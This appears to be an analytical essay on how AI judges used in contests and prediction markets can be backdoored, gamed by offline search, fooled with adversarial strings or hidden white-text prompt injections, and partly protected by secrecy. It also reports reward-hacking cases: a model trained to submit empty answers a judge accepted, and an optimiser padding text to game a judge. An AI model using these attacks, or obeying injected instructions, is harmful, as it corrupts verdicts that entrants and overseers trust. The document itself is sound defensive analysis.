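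A clean scan is some evidence against a backdoor, but not proof. The scanner may do worse when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 random outputs from a model with a Harry Potter backdoor was related to the backdoor. The scanner also looks for phrases that make the output unusually predictable, and these may not stand out in a judge that only answers "accept" or "reject". *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) argues that no detector can work against every attacker without assumptions about the attack or the data.

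Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues illustrate this with a program that adds numbers and gives a wrong answer for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. If the errors are independent, all three steps are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer nearly always gives the correct sum. The attacker can't target a particular x and y because the program never receives them together.

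This works because addition's simple structure lets the user split one problem into random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the idea to tasks where the true answers closely follow certain mathematical functions, but nobody knows how to split the problem of judging an essay's merits this way.

For most contests, a simple precaution is to use weights that a developer with no stake in the contest released before anyone announced it. They might still contain a backdoor, but the operator would probably need the developer's help to use it. Weights that the operator trained or fine-tuned deserve more suspicion.

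### Whether the verdict was right

A judge without a backdoor can still be wrong, and a rerun will repeat its mistakes along with the effects of any manipulated input. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes a study of about 16,000 five-minute Polymarket contracts on Bitcoin's price. Many contracts settled seconds after bursts of buying or selling on the exchange Binance. The researchers estimate that this moved about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones over two months. Recomputing the settlements from the recorded prices would have given the same results.

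To check whether a verdict was right, an auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from the judge. In a contest, experts could grade a sample of entries against the operator's written standard without knowing the verdicts. In a market, the auditor could consult sources the judge didn't use. Some questions, such as whether Zelensky's outfit was a suit, may have no answer that everyone accepts. Gensyn leaves open whose judgment should define the truth in these cases.

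Accuracy can also vary greatly by subject. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports a test of an AI judge on 1,660 market outcomes. According to the summary in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the judge was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84% to 85% of those about politics and cryptocurrency, where its error rate was about 50 times as high.

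### Gensyn's voting model

Because any judge makes mistakes, people need a way to overrule it. Gensyn proposes a system in which an AI judge gives the first answer and token holders can overturn it by a vote. Gensyn models how large a share of the vote this should take. In the model, α is that share, ε is the judge's error rate, an attacker controls some of the votes, and everyone else votes honestly.

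If the judge is right, which has probability 1 − ε, the attacker has to overturn its answer and needs a share α of the votes. If the judge is wrong, the attacker only has to stop the others from correcting it. They need α to do so, which means that an attacker with slightly more than 1 − α can block them. Gensyn measures how easy each attack is by subtracting the share it requires from 1, weights the result by the probability of that case, and takes the larger number:

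$$\text{vulnerability} = \max\{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha),\ \varepsilon\alpha\}$$

This index is not the probability that an attack will succeed, which also depends on how many votes the attacker can get.

A higher threshold protects correct answers but makes wrong ones harder to fix. The best threshold, α = 1 − ε, makes the two terms equal and gives a vulnerability of ε(1 − ε). For a judge that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 4.75%.

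This calculation requires a neutral judge, whose answer doesn't depend on who has bet what. If bettors can influence the first answer, as they can when anyone may propose an outcome to UMA, the designer has to allow for any error rate from 0 to 100%. The worst case is then the larger of α and 1 − α, which is smallest, at 50%, with a simple majority. Gensyn concludes that UMA's existing threshold is the best one for a system whose first answer isn't neutral.

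The index can fall further if a question has several possible answers and the attacker must commit to one wrong answer in advance. With five outcomes, an error rate of 5% and errors spread evenly over the four wrong answers, Gensyn's formula gives about 1.2%. This doesn't help a judge that only accepts or rejects, because there is only one wrong answer.

### When someone crafts the input

The 4.75% figure holds only if the judge's error rate stays at the 5% that the operator used to set the threshold. Gensyn argues that a neutral judge's error rate doesn't respond to bets. But Gensyn's definition of neutrality takes the state of the world as given, including the evidence that the judge reads. If a bettor plants a news story, the judge still counts as neutral because the bets don't affect its ruling, but the story makes it more likely to be wrong.

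In a contest, the person who wants the prize writes the input. Some markets could come to work the same way. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes markets that settle on evidence their own traders submit.

Gensyn doesn't calculate what happens in this case, but its formula can be applied to it. Suppose the operator has set α at 95%, and an entrant finds a way of writing inputs on which the judge is wrong 90% of the time. (The 90% is an assumption for illustration, not a measurement.) Then:

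$$\max\{0.10 \times 0.05,\ 0.90 \times 0.95\} = 0.855$$

The vulnerability rises from 4.75% to 85.5%, because slightly more than 5% of the votes can now block a correction. Nine wallets cast about half of the UMA votes in Polymarket disputes, so the largest of them must hold more than 5% and could block one alone. With a simple majority, the vulnerability for the same input would be 45%. The 95% threshold gives a lower vulnerability than a simple majority only when the error rate is below about 34%.

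Gensyn leaves manipulated data sources to a later post. For errors that attackers can learn, it proposes auditing the judge on past questions. This would measure the ordinary error rate, but it would provide little evidence about how the judge handles inputs crafted to fool it, unless somebody had tried to do so on those questions.

Gensyn also suggests raising or lowering the threshold according to the judge's confidence, provided that this confidence is accurate and bettors can't influence it. A crafted input could break both conditions by making the judge confident in a wrong answer. The threshold would then rise when voters needed it to be lower.

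Watching the average error rate wouldn't help much either. If one input in a hundred is crafted and the judge is wrong on 90% of those, the average rises only from 5% to 5.85%. An operator who expects crafted inputs should set the threshold by the judge's error rate on the worst inputs an attacker could find. To estimate that rate, someone has to search for those inputs.

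## How search on a copy of the judge works

An entrant whose work doesn't deserve the prize can look for such inputs with a simple loop. They propose a new version of the entry, have the judge score it, keep it if it beats the best version so far, and repeat. A language model can write the new versions, so the loop needs almost no human effort.

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran this loop on scientific papers in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026). In each of five rounds, a language model usually wrote four rewordings of a paper's abstract, and an AI reviewer rated the paper six times with each one. If the rewording with the highest average rating beat the current abstract, it became the starting point for the next round. The rest of the paper, about 96.5% of the text, stayed the same. They tried three styles of rewording: keeping the meaning exactly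 the same, writing a fresh abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's claims.

The test covered 80 papers that conferences had rejected and compared eight new reviews of each reworded paper with eight of the original. The best of the three styles raised the rating by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of papers. Each style had a 5% chance of passing that test by luck, so luck alone would produce a significant rise for at most 15% of papers. The successful rewordings added an average of 0.88 points on a 10-point scale when the reviewer was GPT 5.4 Mini and 1.31 when it was Gemini 3 Flash. An attack took about five minutes and cost about $1.

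### What a long search does to quality

Searching against a judge can also make an entry better. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), open-weight judges picked the best of several ordinary answers to a question, and a larger model graded their pick. Picking from 4 answers raised the grade by an average of 7.8 points over taking a single answer, and picking from 40 raised it by 17.2. An honest entrant with a copy of the judge could improve their work this way.

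Longer searches can undo the improvement. Measuring this effect requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human graders are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI therefore used a large scoring model in place of human judgment and trained smaller scoring models to imitate it. A language model then wrote n answers to a question, and the large scoring model graded the answer that a small one scored highest.

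As n grew, the small scorer's marks kept rising, but the true quality rose and then fell. It followed this formula:

$$\text{gain in true quality} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here d measures the strength of the search, and α and β depend on the scorer. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. Because d depends on the logarithm of n, it grows slowly, from 1.65 for the best of 40 answers to 3.13 for the best of 50,000. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain would peak at the best of about 150 answers and be about a third lower at the best of 50,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000.

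Part of the explanation is luck. If a score is the true quality plus a random error, the answer with the highest score probably had an error in its favor. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. But Gao and colleagues show that simple random errors shrink the gain in quality without making quality fall. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, half of the rise in score is real. Since quality did fall, the small scorers' errors can't have been this simple. They may have consistently overrated certain kinds of answer, for example.

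True quality doesn't always fall as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, it either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. With a good enough judge, the reversal might come only at an n far larger than any entrant could run.

Training the judge on more data moves that point only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, searches of up to 8,192 answers, and scorers trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true quality that a search could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root is only about 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. In the paper's theoretical model, the number of answers worth choosing from can grow at most roughly in proportion to the training data,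 and trying more answers than that can raise the score without improving the quality.

Nobody in these experiments was trying to cheat, and the candidates were ordinary answers, but a search can find a judge's weaknesses without being directed to them. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a contract-review system in which one model kept rewriting another's instructions to get better scores from a judge. The first model learned which terms the judge favored and instructed the other to pad every explanation with them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more accurate at finding faults in contracts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that Wahi's figures come from observations in practice, not a controlled comparison. The test sets were also small, with 9 to 100 cases.

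In a more extreme example, Li, Wu and Liu (*AdvJudge-Zero*, 2025; accepted at NeurIPS 2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a judge, Qwen3-30B, accepted its answer. Each training run produced 8,000 answers, and in 8 of 20 runs the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones. The model had learned to submit empty answers, which made up 88% of all the wrong answers the judge accepted.

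### Verdicts, scores and weights

An entrant who wants an undeserved prize only needs a version that the judge accepts, whatever its quality. How fast they find one depends on what they learn from each trial.

If they see only verdicts, they learn very little from a rejection. Even after a hundred rejections, they can't tell which version came closest, so they don't know which one to build on and can only keep guessing.

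A judge that answers "Yes" or "No" calculates a score, z, for each of these words before it writes one. Li, Wu and Liu call the difference the gap:

$$F = z(\text{No}) - z(\text{Yes})$$

At temperature zero, the judge rejects the entry if F is above zero and accepts it if F is below zero. The probability of "Yes" rather than "No" is 1/(1 + e^F), which is about 2% at F = 4 and 27% at F = 1. The judge rejects entries with either value, but an entrant who can see F knows that the entry at F = 1 is much closer to passing and should be the starting point for the next round. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a yes-or-no verdict as a "thresholded, one-bit degradation" of these probabilities.

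Suppose an entry contains 13 wording choices with two options each, and the judge accepts only one combination. A random guess has a 1 in 8,192 chance of being accepted. If the choices affect F independently, an entrant who can see F can find the accepted combination in 14 runs, one for the starting version and one to check whether F falls when each choice is changed. Real wording choices interact, so the reduction in runs would usually be smaller.

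Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested how much seeing the reviewer's scores helps a search, using rejected papers and with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4 as reviewers. At each of 32 steps, a language model saw the previous versions of an abstract with their scores and wrote eight new ones. The papers started at an average of 2.3 on the NeurIPS scale of 1 to 6. The same number of paraphrases written without the scores raised the average only to 2.5. With the scores, the search raised it to between 2.9 and 4.8, depending on which model wrote the paraphrases.

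Some commercial judging services return detailed scores to any user. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested Alibaba's PAI-Judge, which marks an answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities and overall. Ready-made attacks barely changed the marks in the one case examined. A search guided by the marks did better, and when the attacker also added long irrelevant text, the average mark for the same flawed answer varied from about 3 to 8. But operators have good reason to give detailed scores. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) found that finer scores make a judge better at picking the best of several candidates.

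Someone with the weights can read F for every trial, even if the operator's judge outputs only a verdict. They can also calculate how F would respond to small changes anywhere in the input, and so pick out promising substitutions without testing each one. Text found this way tends to look like gibberish. Li, Wu and Liu measured its perplexity, or how unpredictable it is to a language model, at between a million and a hundred million. Their own method proposes only text to which a model assigns a high probability, and the strings it finds have a perplexity between 1 and 100, so a filter for strange text would probably miss them.

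Anyone who can replay the judge has its weights. Publishing a judge therefore always gives entrants the most informative kind of access, even if its official output is restricted to one word.

### What a private copy adds

An entrant can also search against a live judge, but the operator can limit the number of tries and watch for someone who submits the same essay repeatedly. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) allowed its attack only 25 interactions with the judge, as a realistic limit for someone without a copy. The operator can't limit or see the trials an entrant runs on a private copy.

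In the $50,000 contest, suppose that one version in 10,000 of an undeserving entry flips the verdict, and that the entrant has no better method than trying versions at random. The chance that at least one of n versions succeeds is:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

If the contest allows three entries and the entrant has no copy of the judge, n is 3 and the chance is 0.03%. The chance rises to 0.25% with 25 tries and to 99.3% with 50,000 tries on a private copy.

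Li, Wu and Liu ran about 34,500 trials in 15 to 20 minutes on one A100 chip, using a judge with 7 billion weights and short mathematics questions. At that rate, 50,000 trials would take less than half an hour. A larger judge reading whole essays, or one that writes out its reasons, would be much slower. Even at a hundredth of Li, Wu and Liu's speed, the search would take about two days.

The calculation assumes that every undeserving entry is equally easy to flip. If half had one winning version in 10,000 and the other half had one in 10 million, 50,000 trials per entry would flip nearly all of the first half and 0.5% of the second, or about 50% overall. But an entrant who can see F should need far fewer trials than one who guesses.

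If the official run matches the run on the copy exactly, an entrant with a copy also knows before entering whether a version will win. This makes cheating less of a financial risk. Suppose the contest charged $100 per entry. A blind guess would have an expected return of $5, so it wouldn't be worth the fee. An entrant with a copy pays the $100 only after finding a version that wins $50,000, and doesn't enter if the search fails.

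This certainty depends on the type of judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, distinguishes judges that assess one input at a time from those that compare two or rank several. If the contest ranks entries against each other, entrants can't fully rehearse the official run because they don't have the other entries.

Attackers also cannot fully rehearse the official run if it uses fresh random numbers. If the version they chose wins 60% of the time, their chance of success falls from 99.3% to 0.993 × 0.6, or about 60%. That is still about 2,000 times the chance of success with three blind guesses.

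Randomness also adds work to the search. A version may pass once by luck, so the entrant has to run each promising version several times to learn how often it wins. Li, Zhang and colleagues averaged six reviews for each rewording, and Kaneko averaged eight. If the judge is pinned and always gives the same answer, one run per version is enough.

### Flips found on open-weight judges

Li, Wu and Liu measured how often a search of this kind succeeds. They gave each judge a question, a proposed solution and the correct answer, and asked whether the solution's final answer matched the correct one. Six of the judges were general-purpose models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 billion to 70 billion weights. The questions came from three mathematics sets and one set covering several subjects.

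The search used 50 questions from each set and no list of known tricks. For each question, it collected pieces of text, up to seven tokens long, that the model rated likely at the start of a solution. It then replaced the whole solution with each piece in turn and kept the pieces that changed the judge's "No" to "Yes". Li, Wu and Liu tested the resulting strings on all the wrong answers in the set that the judge normally rejected, which numbered between 887 and 11,400.

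In 22 of the 24 combinations of six judges and four sets, more than 90% of the cases had at least one string that made the judge accept. The typical string was much weaker when used alone, with a median false-positive rate of 30.3%.

The relevant figure depends on whether the attacker can test strings before submitting. Without a copy of the judge, an attacker has to pick one string untested, so their chance of success is close to the rate for a single string. An attacker with a copy can try every string on their own entry and submit one that works. The 90% figure applies to this attacker, who fails only if none of the strings works.

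The results for Llama-3.3-70B on one set of mathematics problems show how the rate grows with the number of strings:

| Strings tried | Share of wrong answers accepted with at least one |
|---|---|
| The top string | 32.7% |
| Top 10 | 61.5% |
| Top 70 | 71.0% |
| All 936 | 99.85% |

The top ten strings together worked on only 61.5% of cases because they mostly worked on the same ones. Ten equally good strings that worked independently would have reached 98%. The remaining cases needed one of the hundreds of weaker strings, which an attacker would be unlikely to choose without a copy of the judge but can easily try with one.

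Li, Wu and Liu compared their strings with ten hand-picked strings from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). Those ten averaged between 54% and 72% on three of the sets and 96.5% on the fourth. For Llama-3.3-70B above, they reached 68%, more than the search's top ten. Much of the search's advantage therefore comes from the number of strings it finds rather than the quality of each one.

The strings worked for different reasons on different judges. Many contained formatting markers that separate the parts of a conversation, or words such as "answer" that a judge might mistake for part of its instructions. Li, Wu and Liu removed these from a set of strings found using other families of models. This cut the success rate from 30.4% to 1.4% on Omni-Judge, a model built to grade mathematics, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% on Qwen3-30B. One ordinary word alone made Qwen3-30B accept between 50%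 and 87% of wrong answers, depending on the set.

They also ran the search directly on Omni-Judge. Most of the strings it found contained the correct answer, so the judge was right to accept them. Only 35 were real flips, and each worked on a single question. Such strings are of little use to someone who wants a trick that works on every question, but one could be enough for an entrant, who has only one entry to get past the judge.

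### Adding text to a full answer

A contest entry of a few characters would look absurd to any reader, so Li, Wu and Liu ran a second test in which they gave the judge a wrong answer in a normal sentence, with one of the strings added at the end. This is closer to real use, because an entrant would keep their work and add or change a little. It is also harder for the attacker, because the judge now has a wrong answer to assess.

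The table gives the share of cases in which at least one string worked, averaged over the four sets:

| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 6.2% | 0% |
| Master-RM | 5.8% | 0% |

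Without any string, these judges accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers. The last two are models trained specially for grading, and Master-RM's developers had trained it to resist strings like these.

Even the lower rates could be expensive in a contest with a fixed prize. If 500 people with undeserving entries tried the strings on a judge with a rate of 3.5%, about 17 of them would find a version that wins, and the operator would owe them $850,000.

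The second column may understate what a determined entrant could do. The search looked for strings that work alone, and nobody repeated it with a full answer in place. The tests of most judges also used only 50 questions from each set and a few hundred strings. An entrant would search with their own entry and could reword any part of it, not just add to the end.

### Judges that reason, and larger judges

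All of these judges give their verdict in the first word they write. A judge that writes out its reasons first is slower to search against, because the entrant has to generate the reasons before seeing how close the verdict was. Such a judge may also be harder to fool. When Li, Wu and Liu tried strings found on other models against one of them, general-verifier, it accepted fewer than 4% of wrong answers in every set.

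But they did not run the full search on general-verifier, and other tests showed weaknesses in it. For 32% of the problems in one mathematics set, it accepted at least one of ten strings that imitated the layout of its own prompt, though the figure for another set was only 1%. When Li, Wu and Liu used it to train a small model, all five runs ended with it accepting large numbers of wrong answers. If a solution broke off without an answer, general-verifier sometimes made one up in its own reasoning and then accepted it.

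There is less evidence on the strongest models. *AdvJudge-Zero* leaves out commercial judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that GPT-4o accepted up to 35% of responses that contained only punctuation, but GPT-4o is now several generations old. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested reworded papers on newer commercial reviewers, though these were small models. The rewording usually changed the score by about one point out of ten, but more than half of the attacks succeeded on papers that the AI reviewer had first rated as a reject.

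The tasks also differ, since checking a final answer against the correct one is much narrower than deciding whether an essay meets a written standard. The peer-review experiments are closer to the contest, but they used only scores. Only the companies that own closed models can run a search with full weights on them, but a replayable judge needs open weights anyway. The best open-weight models are now considerably stronger than any that Li, Wu and Liu tested, so an operator should run a search like theirs on the chosen judge before publishing it.

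## How much protection secrecy gives

An operator could keep the judge secret so that entrants have no copy to search for such inputs. Entrants could still use tricks that work on many models, search on a similar open model, or learn from the secret judge's verdicts.

### Hidden instructions

The crudest trick is to hide instructions to the AI in the submission. In late July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed documents in a Connecticut court that contained instructions, in tiny white type, for any AI model reading them to agree with the filing. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With Them*, reports that someone at the court noticed unusual white space and found the text. The instructions had no effect on the court, which doesn't use AI to process documents. The plaintiff called them an "audit" of the court's systems and hid more messages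 in later filings.

In October, a Taylor & Francis biomechanics journal published a paper containing an instruction for AI reviewers to write a positive review and leave out anything negative. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reports that a marketing professor raised the alarm on LinkedIn. *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) reports that the paper's authors admitted hiding the instruction in a revised manuscript, in white one-point type. Taylor & Francis retracted the paper in November for breaching its editorial policies (Times Higher Education, *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation*, 2026). The journal's acceptance of the paper doesn't show that the instruction helped, since the reviewers may all have been human.

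Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, hid a sentence recommending acceptance in four versions of one urology paper. Three small commercial models, all now old, never recommended acceptance without the hidden sentence but did so nearly every time with it. A stricter prompt stopped one of the three from recommending acceptance, though the scores it gave still rose.

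In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) had four models review 180 medical manuscripts, then hid an instruction in each that asked for the opposite verdict. The verdict changed in 84.4% of cases, and in 76.8% when the prompt warned the models to disregard such instructions. But the models had accepted most of the manuscripts at first, so 643 of the 720 instructions asked for rejection, whereas someone trying to cheat would ask for acceptance. Of the 77 instructions that asked for acceptance, 58 (75%) succeeded without the warning and 31 (40%) with it. Some of those verdicts might have changed even without a hidden instruction, and the study can't show how many because each model reviewed each version of a manuscript only once.

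Newer models can still be manipulated by hidden instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, on 898 papers. They altered a font so that people saw ordinary text about copyright, while text-extraction software picked up an instruction to give only a positive review. This raised low-scoring papers to acceptance level in "a substantial fraction of cases", though the effect differed sharply between model families.

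Secrecy about the judge doesn't prevent any of this, because an attacker only needs to know that an AI may read the text. Publishing the inputs helps more. Koebler found the Connecticut instructions in the court's public files. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found another hidden instruction by searching a preprint for the word "Ignore". Replay requires the operator to record the exact text that reached the judge, and the operator can publish that text while keeping the judge secret. Accepting only plain text, as the $50,000 contest does, also rules out white type and altered fonts.

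### Tricks that anyone can look up

Anyone can try other, published tricks on a judge they have never seen. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, showed that judges accept trivial answers such as a colon or "Thought process:", and it lists the strings. The ten strings that Li, Wu and Liu tested often fooled general-purpose judges, but on four judges trained specially for grading, any of the ten worked for no more than 0.7% of wrong answers.

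An older example shows how much a public prompt can reveal even if the weights are secret. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng and colleagues entered a "null model", which gave the same answer to every question, in the popular benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. The judge, a version of GPT-4, compared each answer with one from another model. The researchers didn't have the judge's weights, and they didn't allow themselves to use the benchmark's questions. But they knew the layout of the judge's prompt, and they wrote their answer so that it seemed to end the real comparison and start a new one. After the benchmark's adjustment for length, an answer based on the layout alone won about 77% of comparisons, and a search using other questions raised this to 86.5%.

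*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* tested 15 attacks, several of which simply insert stock text. The most effective attack combined several of these insertions, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions and a false claim that the task was complete. On translation tasks, it raised a bad answer's score in 94.6% of cases, after adjusting for any change in quality. Having judges compare the bad answer with a good one helped, but they still failed to pick the good one 51.1% of the time.

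The same study found that seven attacks raised scores from GPT-5, a closed model, in 83% of cases on average, compared with 92% for the open model gpt-oss-120B. The average rise was about 1.2 points out of ten for GPT-5 and 2.6 for gpt-oss-120B. A rise of 1.2 points might carry a borderline entry past a threshold but would do little for one far below it. GPT-5's smaller rise probably isn't due to its secret weights, because most of these attacks don't use weights.

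### Searching on a stand-in

A more patient cheat can search for an input that exploits an open model, then submit it to the secret judge. This works only if the input transfers, meaning that it also exploits the secret judge. Transfer is plausible because many models are trained on similar text, and some are derived from the same earlier model.

Li, Wu and Liu tested this on a model with 70 billion weights that scores answers from 1 to 5. Adding strings found on a yes-or-no judge with 3 billion weights led it to give a 4 or 5 to an average of 80.9% of 100 bad answers, up from 37.7% without them. The best string earned a high score every time. So an attacker may not need a model that is as large as the target or gives verdicts in the same form. But this test covered only one target, and both models belonged to the Llama family, so the strings may not transfer as well to an unrelated judge.

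The tests on specialized judges gave mixed results. Strings from general-purpose models transferred well to Omni-Judge but stayed under 4% on general-verifier. The strings that reached 32% there imitated general-verifier's prompt. An attacker needs to know the prompt's layout to write them, but doesn't need the model's weights.

Text tuned closely to one model's weights seems to transfer worst. After adjusting for changes in quality, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* found that attacks using one model's internal calculations had little effect on other judges and on average lowered the scores they gave. *Turning Bias into Bugs* found that each judge rewards different changes in style, so those that work on one judge don't readily transfer to another. Attacks that alter images may transfer better. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports that alterations found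 on an open model with 7 billion weights transferred robustly to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

An attacker who doesn't know the judge's prompt is less sure that an attack will work. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* tested the same attack, a false claim that the task was complete, on Llama-3.1-8B with three widely used prompts. The attack succeeded in 7% of comparisons with the first prompt, 0% with the second and 73% with the third. Keeping the prompt's layout and exact wording secret might therefore protect a judge with fewer drawbacks than keeping the weights secret, as long as the operator still publishes the standard that entries must meet.

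### Alibaba's closed judge

Few studies have attacked a judging service whose owner reveals almost nothing about it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* attacks one, Alibaba's PAI-Judge, which has a standard version and a Plus version. Alibaba doesn't disclose the models, the prompts or any filters.

Ready-made attacks barely moved the marks. A search guided by the marks didn't raise them reliably until the researchers also added long irrelevant text, and even then the marks went up and down. On the Plus version, its average mark for five qualities reached nearly 9 with an input of about 610 characters. The overall mark fell to about 1 at 1,005 and 1,585 characters and was about 8 at 2,000.

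Someone who chose a length blindly could have received a 1 instead of an 8. A contest that accepts three entries and returns only verdicts would have given the researchers far less information. The test covered a single answer, so it shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

### The odds for a cheat

Secrecy lowers a cheat's chances most when the judge has had its own specialized training and the operator hides the prompt, returns only verdicts, and limits the number of entries. It helps much less when the operator uses a popular open model and only hides which one it is, because a cheat can try versions of an entry on all the likely models and submit one that passes on most of them. None of these studies tested the same attacker against the same judge with and without a copy of the judge, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

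The earlier calculation for the $50,000 contest gave a cheat a 0.03% chance with three blind tries and 99.3% with 50,000 tries on a private copy. That comparison flatters secrecy, because it assumed that a cheat without a copy would choose versions at random. In practice they would submit versions that had worked on similar models. Suppose that this gives each entry a 5% chance (an assumption, not a measurement) and that the three tries are independent:

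$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

Secrecy would then cut a cheat's chance of winning from 99.3% to 14%. But if 500 people tried it, about 71 would win, and the operator would owe them more than $3.5 million. A $100 entry fee wouldn't deter them, since each entry would return far more than that on average. With that fee, cheating would lose money only if the chance of winning fell below 0.2% per entry. A fixed prize this large therefore needs far better protection than a leaderboard score.

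### How a secret gets out

A secret judge may not stay secret, because the operator has to announce verdicts and every verdict reveals something about the judge. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, a program chose among eight changes of style, such as making an answer longer, and learned which ones raised the scores given by each judge, including closed models. With 25 queries per answer, it raised the scores of more than 65% of answers, typically by one or two points on a nine-point scale. However, the answers were good to begin with and any increase counted as a success, so this is weaker evidence about how much the method would help undeserving entries.

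Entrants can still learn from each other's results when an operator limits each of them to three tries. If the contest publishes 500 entries with their verdicts after each round, anyone can use them to choose or train a stand-in for the AI judge that rules in the same way. Publishing fewer verdicts would slow this down, but would also make it harder for outsiders to notice unfair ones.

Outsiders can sometimes recover part of a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20. The final layer is a small fraction of a model, and the method relied on interface features that providers have since restricted. Copying a whole judge this way would be far harder than searching for exploits on a similar model.

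People can also leak a secret judge. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online without permission. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. In one respect, a leaked judge is worse than a published one. Anyone can search a published judge for exploits, including honest researchers who would report what they find. If an employee sells a copy to one entrant, only that entrant can search it, and the operator keeps trusting verdicts it should doubt.

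### Apple's NeuralHash

Secrecy fails fastest when the operator has to put the model on other people's devices. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos on users' iPhones for known images of child sexual abuse before the phones uploaded them to iCloud, its storage service. A neural network called NeuralHash would reduce each photo to a 96-bit fingerprint, designed to stay the same if someone resized or recompressed the picture. The phone would compare this fingerprint with those of known illegal images without revealing the result to the user.

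Apple had described the system but hadn't released the network. Within two weeks, a developer found a version of it in the iPhone's operating system and published instructions for extracting it. The same day, a researcher used the extracted network to make a patch of grey noise with the same fingerprint as a photo of a dog. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek et al., 2022) later showed that small alterations could also change a picture's fingerprint, which would let an illegal image escape detection.

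Apple replied that the extracted network was not the final version, and that its servers would check apparent matches with a second, secret fingerprinting network before a person looked at them. The second network would never be on anyone's phone, so outsiders could not extract it the same way. Apple later dropped the plan, mainly because of objections about privacy and surveillance, so nobody learned how long the second network would have stayed secret.

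A fingerprint is much simpler than a verdict on an essay, but the attack worked like an offline search. Once people had the network, they could test as many images as they liked without Apple seeing any of them. An operator who includes a judge in an app, for instance so that entrants can check their drafts, should assume somebody will extract it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers often dismiss this kind of protection as "security through obscurity". The objection goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who set out rules for military ciphers in 1883. One was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it. Another was that the key should be easy to remember and change, so he accepted secrecy as long as the secret was small and replaceable.

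A judge's weights are much larger than a cipher key and harder to replace. A modern key may be 32 bytes long, while a judge with 70 billion weights in 16-bit format takes up 140 gigabytes. Users can instantly replace a leaked key with one that is just as good, but an operator whose judge leaks has to find or train another, test its accuracy, and explain to earlier entrants why the standard may have shifted. The new judge may also share many of the old one's weaknesses, especially if both come from the same model family.

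An almost correct key is no help in breaking a good cipher, but an attacker who has a model similar to the secret judge can use it to find inputs that often work on the real one. In Li, Wu and Liu's test, a judge with 3 billion weights was similar enough for this, even though its target had about 23 times as many.

The prompt looks more like a key, since it is short and the operator can change it at will. But it has to state the judging standard in sensible language, so there are fewer possible prompts than random keys, and rewording it may change how the judge treats honest entries. A random number drawn after entries close would fit Kerckhoffs's rules better.

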